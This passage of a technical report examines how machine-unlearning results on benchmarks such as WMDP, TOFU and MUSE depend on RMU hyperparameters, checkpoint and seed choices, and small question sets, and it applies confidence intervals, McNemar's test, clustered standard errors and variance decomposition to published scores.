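# Hyperparameter tuning, checkpoint selection and statistical reporting in unlearning results

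## How an unlearning result is produced and reported

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained machine-learning model while leaving its other abilities intact. In a large language model, that knowledge might be one person's biographical details, the text of a copyrighted novel, or how to make a virus more dangerous. Researchers mostly report success as accuracy on questions about the unwanted knowledge, which should fall, and accuracy on other questions, which should hold steady. These scores depend partly on the settings researchers chose and partly on chance, and both affect how far the scores can be trusted.

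*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software library that brings together the field's methods and tests, defines unlearning as removing the influence of a "forget set" from a model, so that the model loses the associated capabilities without performing worse elsewhere. The forget set is the data or test questions that represent the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents the knowledge to keep. The forget score and the retain score are the model's performance on the two kinds of question after unlearning.

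### Two aims under one name

Sometimes the target is a known set of training documents, as when a person asks a company to delete them. The ideal outcome is then clearly defined as the model that would have resulted from training without those documents, which this report calls the retain model. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, describes comparison with such a model as the gold standard. It adds that this comparison is rarely feasible for large language models, because outsiders often cannot get the training data and retraining costs too much.

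The other aim is to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge, such as the laboratory methods behind biological weapons. Nobody has a complete list of the documents that contain this knowledge, because it is scattered through textbooks, papers and forum posts, much of it mixed with material worth keeping. Researchers therefore have to use a set of test questions as a proxy for it. Lower accuracy on these questions is better until it reaches the level of guessing, whereas under the first aim a method can forget too much as well as too little, because the goal is to match a retain model, which never saw the data.

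Unlearning research has come to rely on question sets. Thaker and colleagues found that 82 percent of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public reading list evaluated their methods with forget and retain questions. Five benchmarks accounted for almost half of the papers, and two of those, TOFU and WMDP, accounted for 31 percent. Papers that used the top five also drew about 80 percent of the citations in the collection. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the list may reflect its curators' tastes. Still, so many papers use these two benchmarks that a weakness in how researchers produce TOFU or WMDP scores affects many published results.

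### The benchmarks

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) serves the second aim. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions are proxies that cover knowledge leading up to or closely related to the dangerous material, because a public exam on that material would itself be a hazard.

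Li and colleagues give the model each question without worked examples, compare the values it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and count the highest as its answer. Guessing would score about 25 percent. The retain test is MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They also use MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the model's conversation. They attempted unlearning only for biology and cybersecurity because they were less sure that removing chemistry would be worth the damage to general ability.

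An unlearning method for WMDP trains on a separate body of text rather than on the benchmark's questions. For biology, this text is the research papers the question writers worked from, and for cybersecurity, it is passages from GitHub that matched a list of search terms.

TOFU serves the first aim. To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 in all. They then fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on the whole set, which was the only place the models could have learned the facts. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 percent), which means 40, 200 or 400 questions. Because the data are small and fully known, anyone can build the retain model by fine-tuning on the remaining authors. TOFU's main forget score, "forget quality", is the p-value of a statistical test of whether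 the unlearned model's answers differ from the retain model's. Unlike in WMDP, the forget score is computed on the same question-and-answer pairs that a method trains on to forget.

The MUSE benchmark tests whether an unlearning method has removed a model's knowledge of particular news articles and copyrighted books, its memory of their wording, and signs that it was trained on them. Dorna and colleagues rank MUSE with TOFU and WMDP as the most cited and used unlearning benchmarks.

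### The RMU loss and its settings

Li and colleagues introduced WMDP together with an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which has since become a standard point of comparison. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. RMU corrupts the activations at one layer when the text is hazardous and preserves them when the text is ordinary. The later layers then receive input they cannot use, so the model gets worse at answering questions on the hazardous subject.

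In practice the researcher keeps a frozen copy of the original model and draws a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length one, which stays fixed for the whole run. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

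Here $M(t)$ is the list of activations for token $t$ at the chosen layer $\ell$, $x_f$ is a passage of hazardous text with $L_f$ tokens, and $x_r$ is a passage of ordinary text with $L_r$ tokens. The first term, the forget loss, pushes activations on hazardous text toward $c\mathbf{u}$, the random direction $\mathbf{u}$ scaled by a factor $c$. The second, the retain loss, penalises differences from the frozen model's activations on ordinary text, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Training updates only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it.

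A researcher running RMU has to choose at least five settings. For Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, the first three values below come from Li and colleagues. Their account of RMU's settings gives no learning rate, and they tried 150, 300 and 500 steps but do not say which they kept. The last two values therefore come from Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), who reran RMU in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*.

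| Setting | What it controls | Value for Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer ($\ell$) | Where in the network the method disturbs activations | 7 |
| Steering coefficient ($c$) | How large activations on hazardous text should become | 6.5 |
| Retain weight ($\alpha$) | How strongly the loss protects ordinary text | 1,200 |
| Learning rate | The size of each change to the weights | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Number of steps | How many changes the run makes before it stops | 500 |

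These settings interact. Dang and colleagues held the coefficient $c$ at 6.5 and varied the layer from 3 to 31. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and did little from layer 11 on. They attribute this to activations growing larger in later layers. When the activations are already larger than $c$, they argue, the forget loss fails to converge and the activations barely change. They also found that a larger coefficient lowers WMDP accuracy further and, past some point, also lowers MMLU accuracy.

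Good hyperparameter values do not carry over from one model to another. For the larger models Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, Li and colleagues used a coefficient of 300 instead of 6.5, with retain weights of 350 and 1,600. Each new model needs a new search, which gives researchers another opportunity to choose among results.

Older papers use a different name for the method and a different size of benchmark. The first release had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's web announcement *The WMDP Benchmark*, and the method was then called CUT. It steered activations on hazardous text toward what a novice's activations might look like. Li and colleagues later found that the direction made no difference and that the gain came from making the activations larger, so they substituted a random direction and renamed the method. Scores from the two releases should not appear in the same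 table.

### From a grid of configurations to one printed row

The best-known result in this literature is for RMU on Zephyr-7B. Li and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 63.7 to 31.2 percent in biology and from 44.0 to 28.2 percent in cybersecurity, while MMLU fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. In biology, the model went from about 811 correct answers to about 397, where guessing would give 318. RMU removed roughly five sixths of the model's advantage over guessing in each field. Producing any such result takes several steps, and each involves either a choice or chance.

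Researchers start making choices before the first run, when they select the data. Li and colleagues assembled retain texts on general biology and computing, but found that RMU performed better when the retain text was unlike the forget text, so they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Researchers also choose the retain test. After RMU, overall MMLU accuracy fell by one point, but accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent, about the level of guessing, and on computer security from 65.0 to 45.0 percent. A researcher who used only those two subjects for the retain score would conclude that the same model was badly damaged.

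Researchers then choose a grid of configurations to search, where a configuration is one full choice of settings. Three candidate values for each of RMU's five settings give 243 configurations. Researchers don't have to run them all, but they decide which values to try, how finely to space them and when to stop. A wider search gives a method more chances to produce a good result, even if the method is no better.

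Each configuration then needs at least one run, and the result of a run depends partly on chance. The unlearning seed, the number that fixes a run's random draws, determines, for example, the order of the training passages. In RMU it also determines the vector $\mathbf{u}$, so two runs with identical settings but different seeds push the activations toward different targets. The training seed, which fixes the random draws in the original training, matters as well. Zephyr-7B was trained elsewhere, so every researcher starts from the same weights. In TOFU the researcher fine-tunes both the starting model and the retain model, and another seed would have produced slightly different versions of each.

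A run can also produce many checkpoints, which are sets of weights saved along the way, and the choice of which to keep can matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues tracked RMU on Yi-34B, activations on hazardous text rose sharply only after about 200 steps, so stopping at step 150 would probably yield a very different model from stopping at step 300. Progress need not be steady either. Maini and colleagues plotted general ability and forgetting after every pass through the forget set. For two of their four methods, general ability collapsed while forgetting improved, then ability partly recovered and the forgetting wore off. They reported results for the whole run. Reporting a single checkpoint from such a run involves a choice, even if the researchers decided in advance to use the last one.

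Scoring also introduces chance, because a benchmark is only a sample of the questions its writers could have asked, and a slightly different sample would have given a slightly different score. The researcher now has many candidate models, each with a forget score and a retain score, and needs a rule for choosing one.

Published rules for choosing a configuration vary, even within a paper. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, propose a method that concentrates unlearning on a text's more informative words. For TOFU, they multiplied a measure of the remaining gap to the retain model by the percentage loss in general ability, and kept the configuration with the smallest product. Both factors are also among the results they report. For WMDP, they instead chose each method's configuration so that MMLU accuracy, which was 45 percent before unlearning, came out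 close to 35 percent. Their own method scored 36.5 percent on biology, 29.8 on cybersecurity and 35.2 on MMLU. The MMLU figure reflects the target they had set, so only the other two are useful for comparing the methods.

If researchers choose a hyperparameter setting or checkpoint by its score on the test benchmark, the same questions whose scores the paper reports, the choice depends partly on chance and the reported score will tend to be too high. This error is called selection bias. Using a separate validation set for the choice, and leaving it out of the reported result, would guard against this bias. But Thaker and colleagues observe that unlearning benchmarks encourage researchers to fit the test questions, partly because the benchmarks lack a held-out set.

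The published result is one model's scores, rounded to one decimal place. The model card for the released weights, the Center for AI Safety's *Zephyr RMU*, gives the same figures as the paper, and they are fine as a description of those weights. But readers usually take them to show what RMU would do if someone else ran it on the same model.

Dang and colleagues ran RMU on the same model, with the same layer, coefficient and retain weight as the original. They got 28.8 percent on biology, 28.8 on cybersecurity and 56.8 on MMLU. Biology was 2.4 points lower than in the original row, cybersecurity 0.6 points higher and MMLU 0.3 lower. Zephyr-7B without unlearning scored 43.5 on cybersecurity in their table and 44.0 in the original, which suggests some difference in the testing itself. The learning rate, the number of steps and the seed could each account for part of the rest, but the two rows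 are not enough to separate their effects. Dang and colleagues' own variant, Adaptive RMU, scored 23.7 on biology at that layer, 5.1 points below their run of plain RMU, but also lost 1.8 points on MMLU. The 2.4-point biology gap between two runs of nominally the same method is nearly half as large as the 5.1-point improvement from the new variant.

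## How many questions a forgetting score rests on

A forgetting score would differ somewhat on another sample of questions, so how much a gap of 2.4 or 5.1 points means depends first on the number of questions used. Researchers can estimate this variation, but Miller (2024) observed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that question-and-answer benchmarks usually come without such an estimate.

### The standard error of an accuracy

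Suppose a model would correctly answer a share $p$ of all the questions anyone could ask about a subject, and a benchmark contains $n$ of them, picked at random. The benchmark accuracy will then scatter around $p$ with a typical error, called the standard error, of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true accuracy $p$ is unknown, so researchers substitute the observed accuracy. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed accuracy to 1.96 above it. If researchers drew many fresh sets of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

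Halving a score's standard error takes four times as many questions. RMU's biology score of 31.2 percent on 1,273 questions has a standard error of 1.3 points and an interval of 28.7 to 33.7 percent. A score of 30 percent on a subset of 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points and an interval of 21 to 39 percent.

A WMDP score is an uncertain measure of forgetting because unlearning aims to remove a field of knowledge, and the 1,273 questions only represent that field. Rerunning the test doesn't reveal this uncertainty, since the scoring rule takes the letter with the highest value and the same weights always give the same answers. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a draw from a much larger unseen population, and the confidence interval describes how well the score carries over to that population. The interval is probably too narrow for WMDP, because experts wrote the questions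 to fit particular threats rather than picking them at random.

Even this minimum is enough to check some claims. In their web announcement of WMDP's first release, Li and colleagues wrote that CUT, the forerunner of RMU, reduced performance "to random chance", which is 25 percent on these four-choice questions. They reported that after CUT, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3 percent on the 1,520 biology questions and 24.9 percent on the 2,225 cybersecurity questions. The 95 percent intervals are 27.0 to 31.6 for biology and 23.1 to 26.7 for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity score is therefore consistent with the claim, but the model still did better than guessing in biology.

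Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. They found similar accuracy on these and on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, and concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge. At a score near 30 percent, 122 questions give a confidence interval of about 8 points either way, so the finding rules out a large difference between the two sets but not a moderate one.

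The simple interval works badly when $n$ is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, made this point in reply to Miller (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the simple interval for large samples). They simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they had set themselves. At 100 questions, intervals with a nominal 95 percent level contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed accuracy $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$ is

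$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

WMDP's cybersecurity set has only 20 questions in its reconnaissance category. If a model got 5 of them right, the simple interval would be 6 to 44 percent and the Wilson interval 11 to 47 percent. If it got none right, the simple interval would shrink to a single point at zero, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval would be 0 to 16 percent. The difference between the intervals matters most for tests with free-form answers, where successful forgetting can push a score close to zero.

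On the full biology set, the two intervals differ by less than a tenth of a point. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple method is fine for thousands of questions, but they argue that the alternatives are about as easy to use and that nobody can say in advance how many questions the simple method needs. They also insist that each subtask of a large benchmark needs its own interval. This matters for unlearning papers, which often draw conclusions from subtasks.

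### What happened to RMU's retained abilities

Thaker and colleagues describe the retain test for WMDP as four MMLU subjects: college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security. Li and colleagues infer from CUT's scores on these subjects that it preserved general biology and computer science but also removed introductory virology and computer security. RMU's scores support only half of that interpretation.

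The number of questions per subject can be inferred from the scores. In college biology, 68.1 and 63.2 percent are 98 and 91 correct answers out of 144, and the other open models' scores also fit 144. In college computer science and computer security, every open model scored a whole percentage, as any model must on 100 questions. The virology scores fit 166. The intervals below treat the scores before and after RMU as if they came from separate sets of questions.

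| MMLU subject | Questions | Before RMU | After RMU | Change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 144 | 68.1 | 63.2 | −4.9 | −15.8 to +6.1 |
| College computer science | 100 | 50.0 | 49.0 | −1.0 | −14.9 to +12.9 |
| Computer security | 100 | 65.0 | 45.0 | −20.0 | −33.5 to −6.5 |
| Virology | 166 | 52.4 | 25.9 | −26.5 | −36.6 to −16.4 |

The losses in computer security and virology clearly exceed the noise. However, there could be a true loss of ten points in either of the two "preserved" subjects, college biology and college computer science. Although the computer science score barely changed, it is hardly better evidence of preservation than the biology score. Pooling these two subjects gives a drop of 3.3 points on 244 questions, with an interval from a 12-point loss to a 5-point gain.

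The larger models add a little evidence. After RMU, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B each answered 7 fewer college biology questions correctly, and Mixtral-8x7B answered 2 fewer. In college computer science, Zephyr-7B answered 1 fewer correctly and Yi-34B 6 fewer, but Mixtral-8x7B answered 3 more. A small real loss in college biology therefore seems more likely than none, although the results are not independent because all three models answered the same 144 questions.

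Overall MMLU accuracy is measured much more precisely. Dang and colleagues count 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. With that many questions, the interval around RMU's one-point fall on Zephyr-7B runs from roughly no loss to a loss of two points. But most of the exam has nothing to do with biology or computing, so the overall score mainly shows that RMU preserved accuracy in distant subjects. Any damage to knowledge close to what was forgotten would appear in the related subjects, which have only 100 to 166 questions each.

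### Comparing two models on the same questions

The intervals in the table are wider than they need to be. The model before unlearning and the model after it answered the same questions, and some questions are hard for both. Miller recommends working with the difference on each question, because the shared difficulty then cancels out. If the two models' scores have correlation $r$ across questions, the standard error of the difference is

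$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

McNemar's test is the standard paired method for answers that are either right or wrong. It counts the questions that only the first model got right and those that only the second got right, and ignores the rest. If the models were equally good, each counted question would be equally likely to fall in either group. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

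The model answered seven fewer college biology questions correctly after RMU. If it lost seven correct answers and gained none, the p-value is 0.016, and the loss is probably real. If it lost twelve and gained five, the p-value is 0.14. Both cases produce the same published scores, 68.1 and 63.2, so we can't tell from those scores whether RMU damaged college biology. The answers to the individual questions could show whether it did, and anyone can get them by running the two public models again.

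The computer security result needs no rerun, because the drop from 65 to 45 is significant at the 0.05 level however the individual answers changed. At most, 55 answers went from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right, which gives a p-value just under 0.05.

Recent work still uses small groups of questions. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares RMU with Adaptive RMU on several groups. In one group all the scores are multiples of 0.05, which suggests about 20 questions. On one of two Llama models, RMU scored 0.50 and Adaptive RMU 0.30, a gap of 20 points, or four questions. Even if RMU correctly answered every question that Adaptive RMU did, McNemar's test would give p = 0.125. On the other Llama model the gap was eight questions, 11 correct against 3, which is significant at the 0.05 level unless the two unlearned models had no correct answers in common.

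A researcher can also work out beforehand how many questions a comparison needs. Miller's formula, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 5 percent level, comes to about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the per-question differences. In his example a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. (He assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, for which his own formula gives 727.) His example uses scores that vary continuously, whereas right-or-wrong answers are noisier. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20 percent of the questions, detecting a ten-point loss takes about 150 questions, a five-point loss 620 and a three-point loss 1,740. College biology, with 144 questions, falls just short of even the first of these.

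A researcher can also get a more precise score from the same questions by recording the probability the model gives to the correct letter, instead of marking its top letter right or wrong. In Miller's example, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, this cuts the variance by two thirds. It measures something slightly different from accuracy, because the correct letter's probability can fall a long way before another letter overtakes it.

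### Questions that share an author or a source

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. TOFU has 20 questions about each invented author, and WMDP's biology questions draw on a collection of research papers, so several may depend on the same paper. If a model has forgotten one fact about an author, it has probably forgotten others too, so a second question about that author adds less information than the first.

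Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions from the same source:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ from source $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average score. The added term is positive if scores on questions from the same source tend to be above or below average together. Miller applied the correction to real results on three benchmarks. The standard error grew by 10 percent on RACE-H, a reading test, and tripled on DROP, where one passage often has many questions.

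With $m$ questions per source and a correlation $\rho$ between questions from the same source, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well this kind of formula predicts the spread of real benchmark scores. In a set of mathematics problems made from templates, $\rho$ was about 0.74. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, $\rho$ was about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

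Neither Miller nor Qiu measured $\rho$ for TOFU or WMDP, but Qiu's two values can be applied to TOFU, which has 20 questions per author. The lower value would multiply TOFU's standard errors by 1.3, and the higher by 3.9. The 400 questions of the largest forget task would then give as much information as about 235 independent questions at the lower value and 27 at the higher.

This method cannot correct the score for the smallest TOFU task, which has two authors. A correction computed from the test questions has to estimate how much sources differ, and two sources provide very little information about that. Qiu tried resampling whole repositories, a method closely related to the clustered standard error. With tasks from two repositories, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true score 53 percent of the time, and with one repository they never did. Estimating $\rho$ from other data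 worked much better. For TOFU, a researcher could unlearn several different pairs of authors and measure how much the results vary.

Clustering matters when a paper claims that its method can make a model forget people in general, because results may vary between authors and two authors are a sample of only two. It doesn't matter when two particular people ask a company to delete their data, because those two are the whole population of interest.

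### How much knowledge could remain

Most experiments try to show that something changed, and an interval that excludes zero is good evidence for that. A safety claim asserts instead that little is left, so it depends on the highest remaining accuracy consistent with the data. This is the upper end of a one-sided interval, calculated using the Wilson formula with $z = 1.645$ for 95 percent confidence.

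For RMU in biology, the upper bound on accuracy is 33.4 percent. The original model scored 38.7 points above guessing, and the unlearned model may have kept up to 8.4 of those points. The best estimate is that RMU removed about five sixths of the advantage, but at 95 percent confidence the data only show that it removed at least 78 percent.

An unlearned model that scores exactly at the guessing level may still know some of the answers, and a test with fewer questions can miss more of that knowledge. Suppose the model gets 25 percent on a four-choice test. The upper bound on its true accuracy is 43 percent with 20 questions, 33 percent with 100 and 27 percent with 1,273. If the model either knows an answer or picks a letter at random, these bounds correspond to knowing up to 24, 10 and 3 percent of the answers. A researcher who tests whether the score differs from 25 percent would find no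 difference in any of the three cases.

The guessing level is only approximately 25 percent, because a damaged model that always picks the same letter scores the share of questions that have that letter as the answer. The bound also applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. Thaker and colleagues found that small, benign changes to benchmark queries could bring back supposedly forgotten information, and more questions in the old format would not have revealed this.

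### TOFU's forget quality

TOFU's main forget score makes the problem of small samples worse, because it rewards a failure to find a difference. Maini and colleagues start from a quantity they call the truth ratio. For each question they take a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat a$ in a similar form, and compute

$$R = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

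where $P$ is the probability the model gives to an answer and the exponents adjust for the answer's length in tokens. A model that knows the fact finds the correct answer much more likely than the wrong ones, so its ratio is low.

Every question in the forget set gives one ratio for the unlearned model and one for the retain model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two collections. For any threshold, one can count the share of each model's ratios that lie below it, and the test statistic $D$ is the largest gap between those shares at any threshold. Forget quality is the p-value, roughly the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

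$$\text{forget quality} \approx 2\,e^{-nD^2}$$

The exponent in the forgetting score contains the squared gap between two models multiplied by the number of questions $n$. TOFU's three tasks have different numbers of questions, so the same gap gives very different scores across them.

| Authors to forget | Questions | Gap needed to reject at 5% | Forget quality when the gap is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
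| 2 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.0007 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.0000002 |

On the smallest task, the number of questions scoring below some threshold can differ between the two models by 12 out of 40 without the test detecting a significant difference. Forget quality would fall from the small task to the large one even if the method worked equally well on both, though forgetting 20 authors may well be harder than forgetting two. Comparing $D$ across the tasks would be more informative than comparing p-values, but $D$ is noisy too. With 40 questions, two independent samples from the same distribution typically give a $D$ of nearly 0.2.

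Very large samples create the opposite problem, because a test can then detect differences too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a paper on credit scoring, describes two samples of 100,000 clients, one 50 percent male and the other 50.5 percent. The test rejects equality with a p-value of 0.15 percent, although no bank would care about the difference. On an unlearning benchmark of that size, practically every method would fail such a test.

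High values are also hard to rank. If an unlearned model behaved exactly like a retain model, and the test's assumptions held, its forget quality would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.9 would be no better than 0.3. The assumptions do not quite hold, because the test requires independent samples and both models answer the same questions. Some questions are harder for both models, which makes the two samples more alike and tends to raise forget quality. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality also changes substantially when researchers use the original answers instead of paraphrases as the reference.

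Among later benchmarks, *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024) keeps the test and treats a high p-value as a sign of effective forgetting. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark of invented people for models that process both text and images, replaces the p-value with one minus a measure of distance between the two distributions. This removes the built-in dependence on $n$, but the new score barely separates good results from bad ones. The model scored 0.85 before any unlearning, where 1 is a perfect match, and no method scored higher.

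An equivalence test would match the claim better. The researcher decides in advance how large a gap from the retain model is acceptable, and reports success only if the upper confidence bound on the gap is below that limit. Using more questions would then make it easier to show that a good method works. With TOFU's 40-question task, hardly any method could pass a strict limit, because 40 questions provide too little evidence that the gap is small.

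### Drops too large to need an interval

When accuracy falls by 30 points, sampling error is not a plausible explanation for the fall itself. RMU's drop in biology from 63.7 to 31.2 percent is about 17 standard errors, even without using the pairing. If clustering tripled the standard error, as it did for DROP, the drop would still be nearly six standard errors. Even 40 independent questions would be enough to show that a change of this size was real.

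But most disputes in this literature are about how much knowledge is left, whether nearby abilities survived and whether a new method beats an old one, rather than whether RMU lowers WMDP accuracy at all. These disputes usually depend on differences of a few points. Dang and colleagues measured a 5.1-point advantage for Adaptive RMU over plain RMU in biology, with an interval of 1.7 to 8.5 points, so the advantage would probably persist on other questions of the same kind. Adaptive RMU's extra 1.8-point loss on MMLU would probably persist too.

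The 2.4-point gap between the original RMU result and Dang and colleagues' rerun has an interval from −1.2 to 6.0, so it might disappear on another set of questions. Both models answered the same 1,273 questions, so the gap comes from differences between the two runs or how they were tested. An interval computed from the questions does not account for those differences.

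## Results from a single random seed

Rerunning an unlearning method would produce a different model, perhaps with a different score. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), a study of the early language model BERT, separates claims about an artifact (one set of trained weights) from claims about the procedure that produced it. A paper that proposes an unlearning method makes a claim about a procedure, but often supports it with a single artifact.

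An unlearned model depends on both the training seed and the unlearning seed. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* that researchers commonly vary only the unlearning seed. They train one model, run the unlearning method on it three, five or ten times, and report the average and the spread.

### Why more unlearning runs cannot replace more trained models

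Suppose a researcher trains $I$ models with different training seeds, runs the unlearning method $J$ times from each, and averages all $IJ$ scores. Lanyon and colleagues split the variance of a single score into two parts. Each trained model has its own average score over all possible unlearning seeds, and $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance of those averages between models. The other part, $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$, is the typical variance between unlearning runs that start from the same model. The variance of the overall average is then

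$$\operatorname{var}[\bar Z] = \frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

Raising $J$ shrinks only the unlearning part. If the one trained model happens to be easy to unlearn, this affects all $J$ runs, and averaging them does not remove the effect. Raising $I$ shrinks both parts, because each new trained model also adds new unlearning runs.

Averaging over several training seeds can give a much more precise result than repeating unlearning on one trained model. For UNSIR, which damages an image classifier with learned noise and then repairs it on retained data, Lanyon and colleagues estimated that forget accuracy has a training variance of 38.6 and an unlearning variance of 22.9, in squared percentage points. With one training seed and ten unlearning seeds, the average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{38.6 + 2.29}$, or 6.4 points. With ten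 training seeds and one unlearning seed each, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{61.5/10}$, or 2.5 points. Even with infinitely many unlearning runs from one model, it would be 6.2 points.

A researcher with one trained model and ten UNSIR runs would see only the spread between those runs, not the variation between trained models. They would typically compute a standard error of $\sqrt{22.9/10}$, or 1.5 points, but the real uncertainty about the method is more than four times as large.

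### Image classifiers with 75 training seeds

Lanyon and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, 75 times from scratch on each of two datasets. CIFAR-100 sorts small photographs into 100 classes, and CIFAR-20 groups those classes into 20 broader ones. The researchers ran each unlearning method ten times from every trained model to forget one whole class, and repeated this for five classes per dataset. The table gives average variances in squared percentage points.

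| Method | Forget accuracy: training | Forget accuracy: unlearning | Retain accuracy: training | Retain accuracy: unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 0.12 | 0.03 | 120.0 | 40.4 |
| SSD, corrected | 455.2 | 0 | 93.0 | 0 |
| LFSSD, original code | 0 | 0 | 10.8 | 0.33 |
| LFSSD, corrected | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
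| Random Labels | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

SSD shrinks the weights that matter for the forget data but not for the retain data. LFSSD is a variant that adjusts for differences between layers. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget data, and Random Labels trains it on wrong labels for those data.

SSD is meant to be deterministic, always producing the same unlearned model from the same trained model. Lanyon and colleagues found that the original code's output depended on how the data were shuffled into batches, and they corrected it. The corrected version's forget accuracy had a standard deviation of about 21 points across trained models. Ten runs from one trained model don't show this variation because they give identical scores, which a reader could easily mistake for reliability.

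SSD is probably more reliable in practice than that number suggests. Lanyon and colleagues kept the settings of the original code and note that the corrected version still needs proper tuning. They also applied the same settings to all 75 models, whereas a developer with one model to unlearn could tune the settings to it.

Small test sets also account for some of the spread. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If a model had an independent 20 percent chance of getting each forgotten-class image right with every seed, its accuracy on that class would still have a variance of 16 across seeds. This could explain a good part of UNSIR's variance of 38.6, but very little of SSD's 455.2.

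Some methods appear to need few training seeds. Random Labels and LFSSD gave the same forget accuracy every time, and retain accuracy varied by less than half a point in four of the seven rows. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that a 95 percent confidence interval two points wide for forget accuracy would require one trained model for LFSSD, about 12 for Bad Teacher and about 184 for UNSIR. These are averages over classes, and UNSIR's variance differed so much between classes that 184 is only a rough guide. A researcher can't know how much a method's results vary without trying at least a few training seeds.

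When Lanyon and colleagues had the models forget one of the 100 classes inside a broader class, the unlearning seed mattered more than the training seed for one method, Random Labels. Its forget accuracy had a variance of 43.4 across unlearning seeds and 7.2 across training seeds. Even so, the mean has a lower standard deviation with ten trained models and one unlearning run each (2.2 points) than with one trained model and ten runs (3.4 points).

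Training costs more than unlearning, which is a reason to do several unlearning runs per trained model. For a fixed budget, Lanyon and colleagues derive the best number of runs per model as

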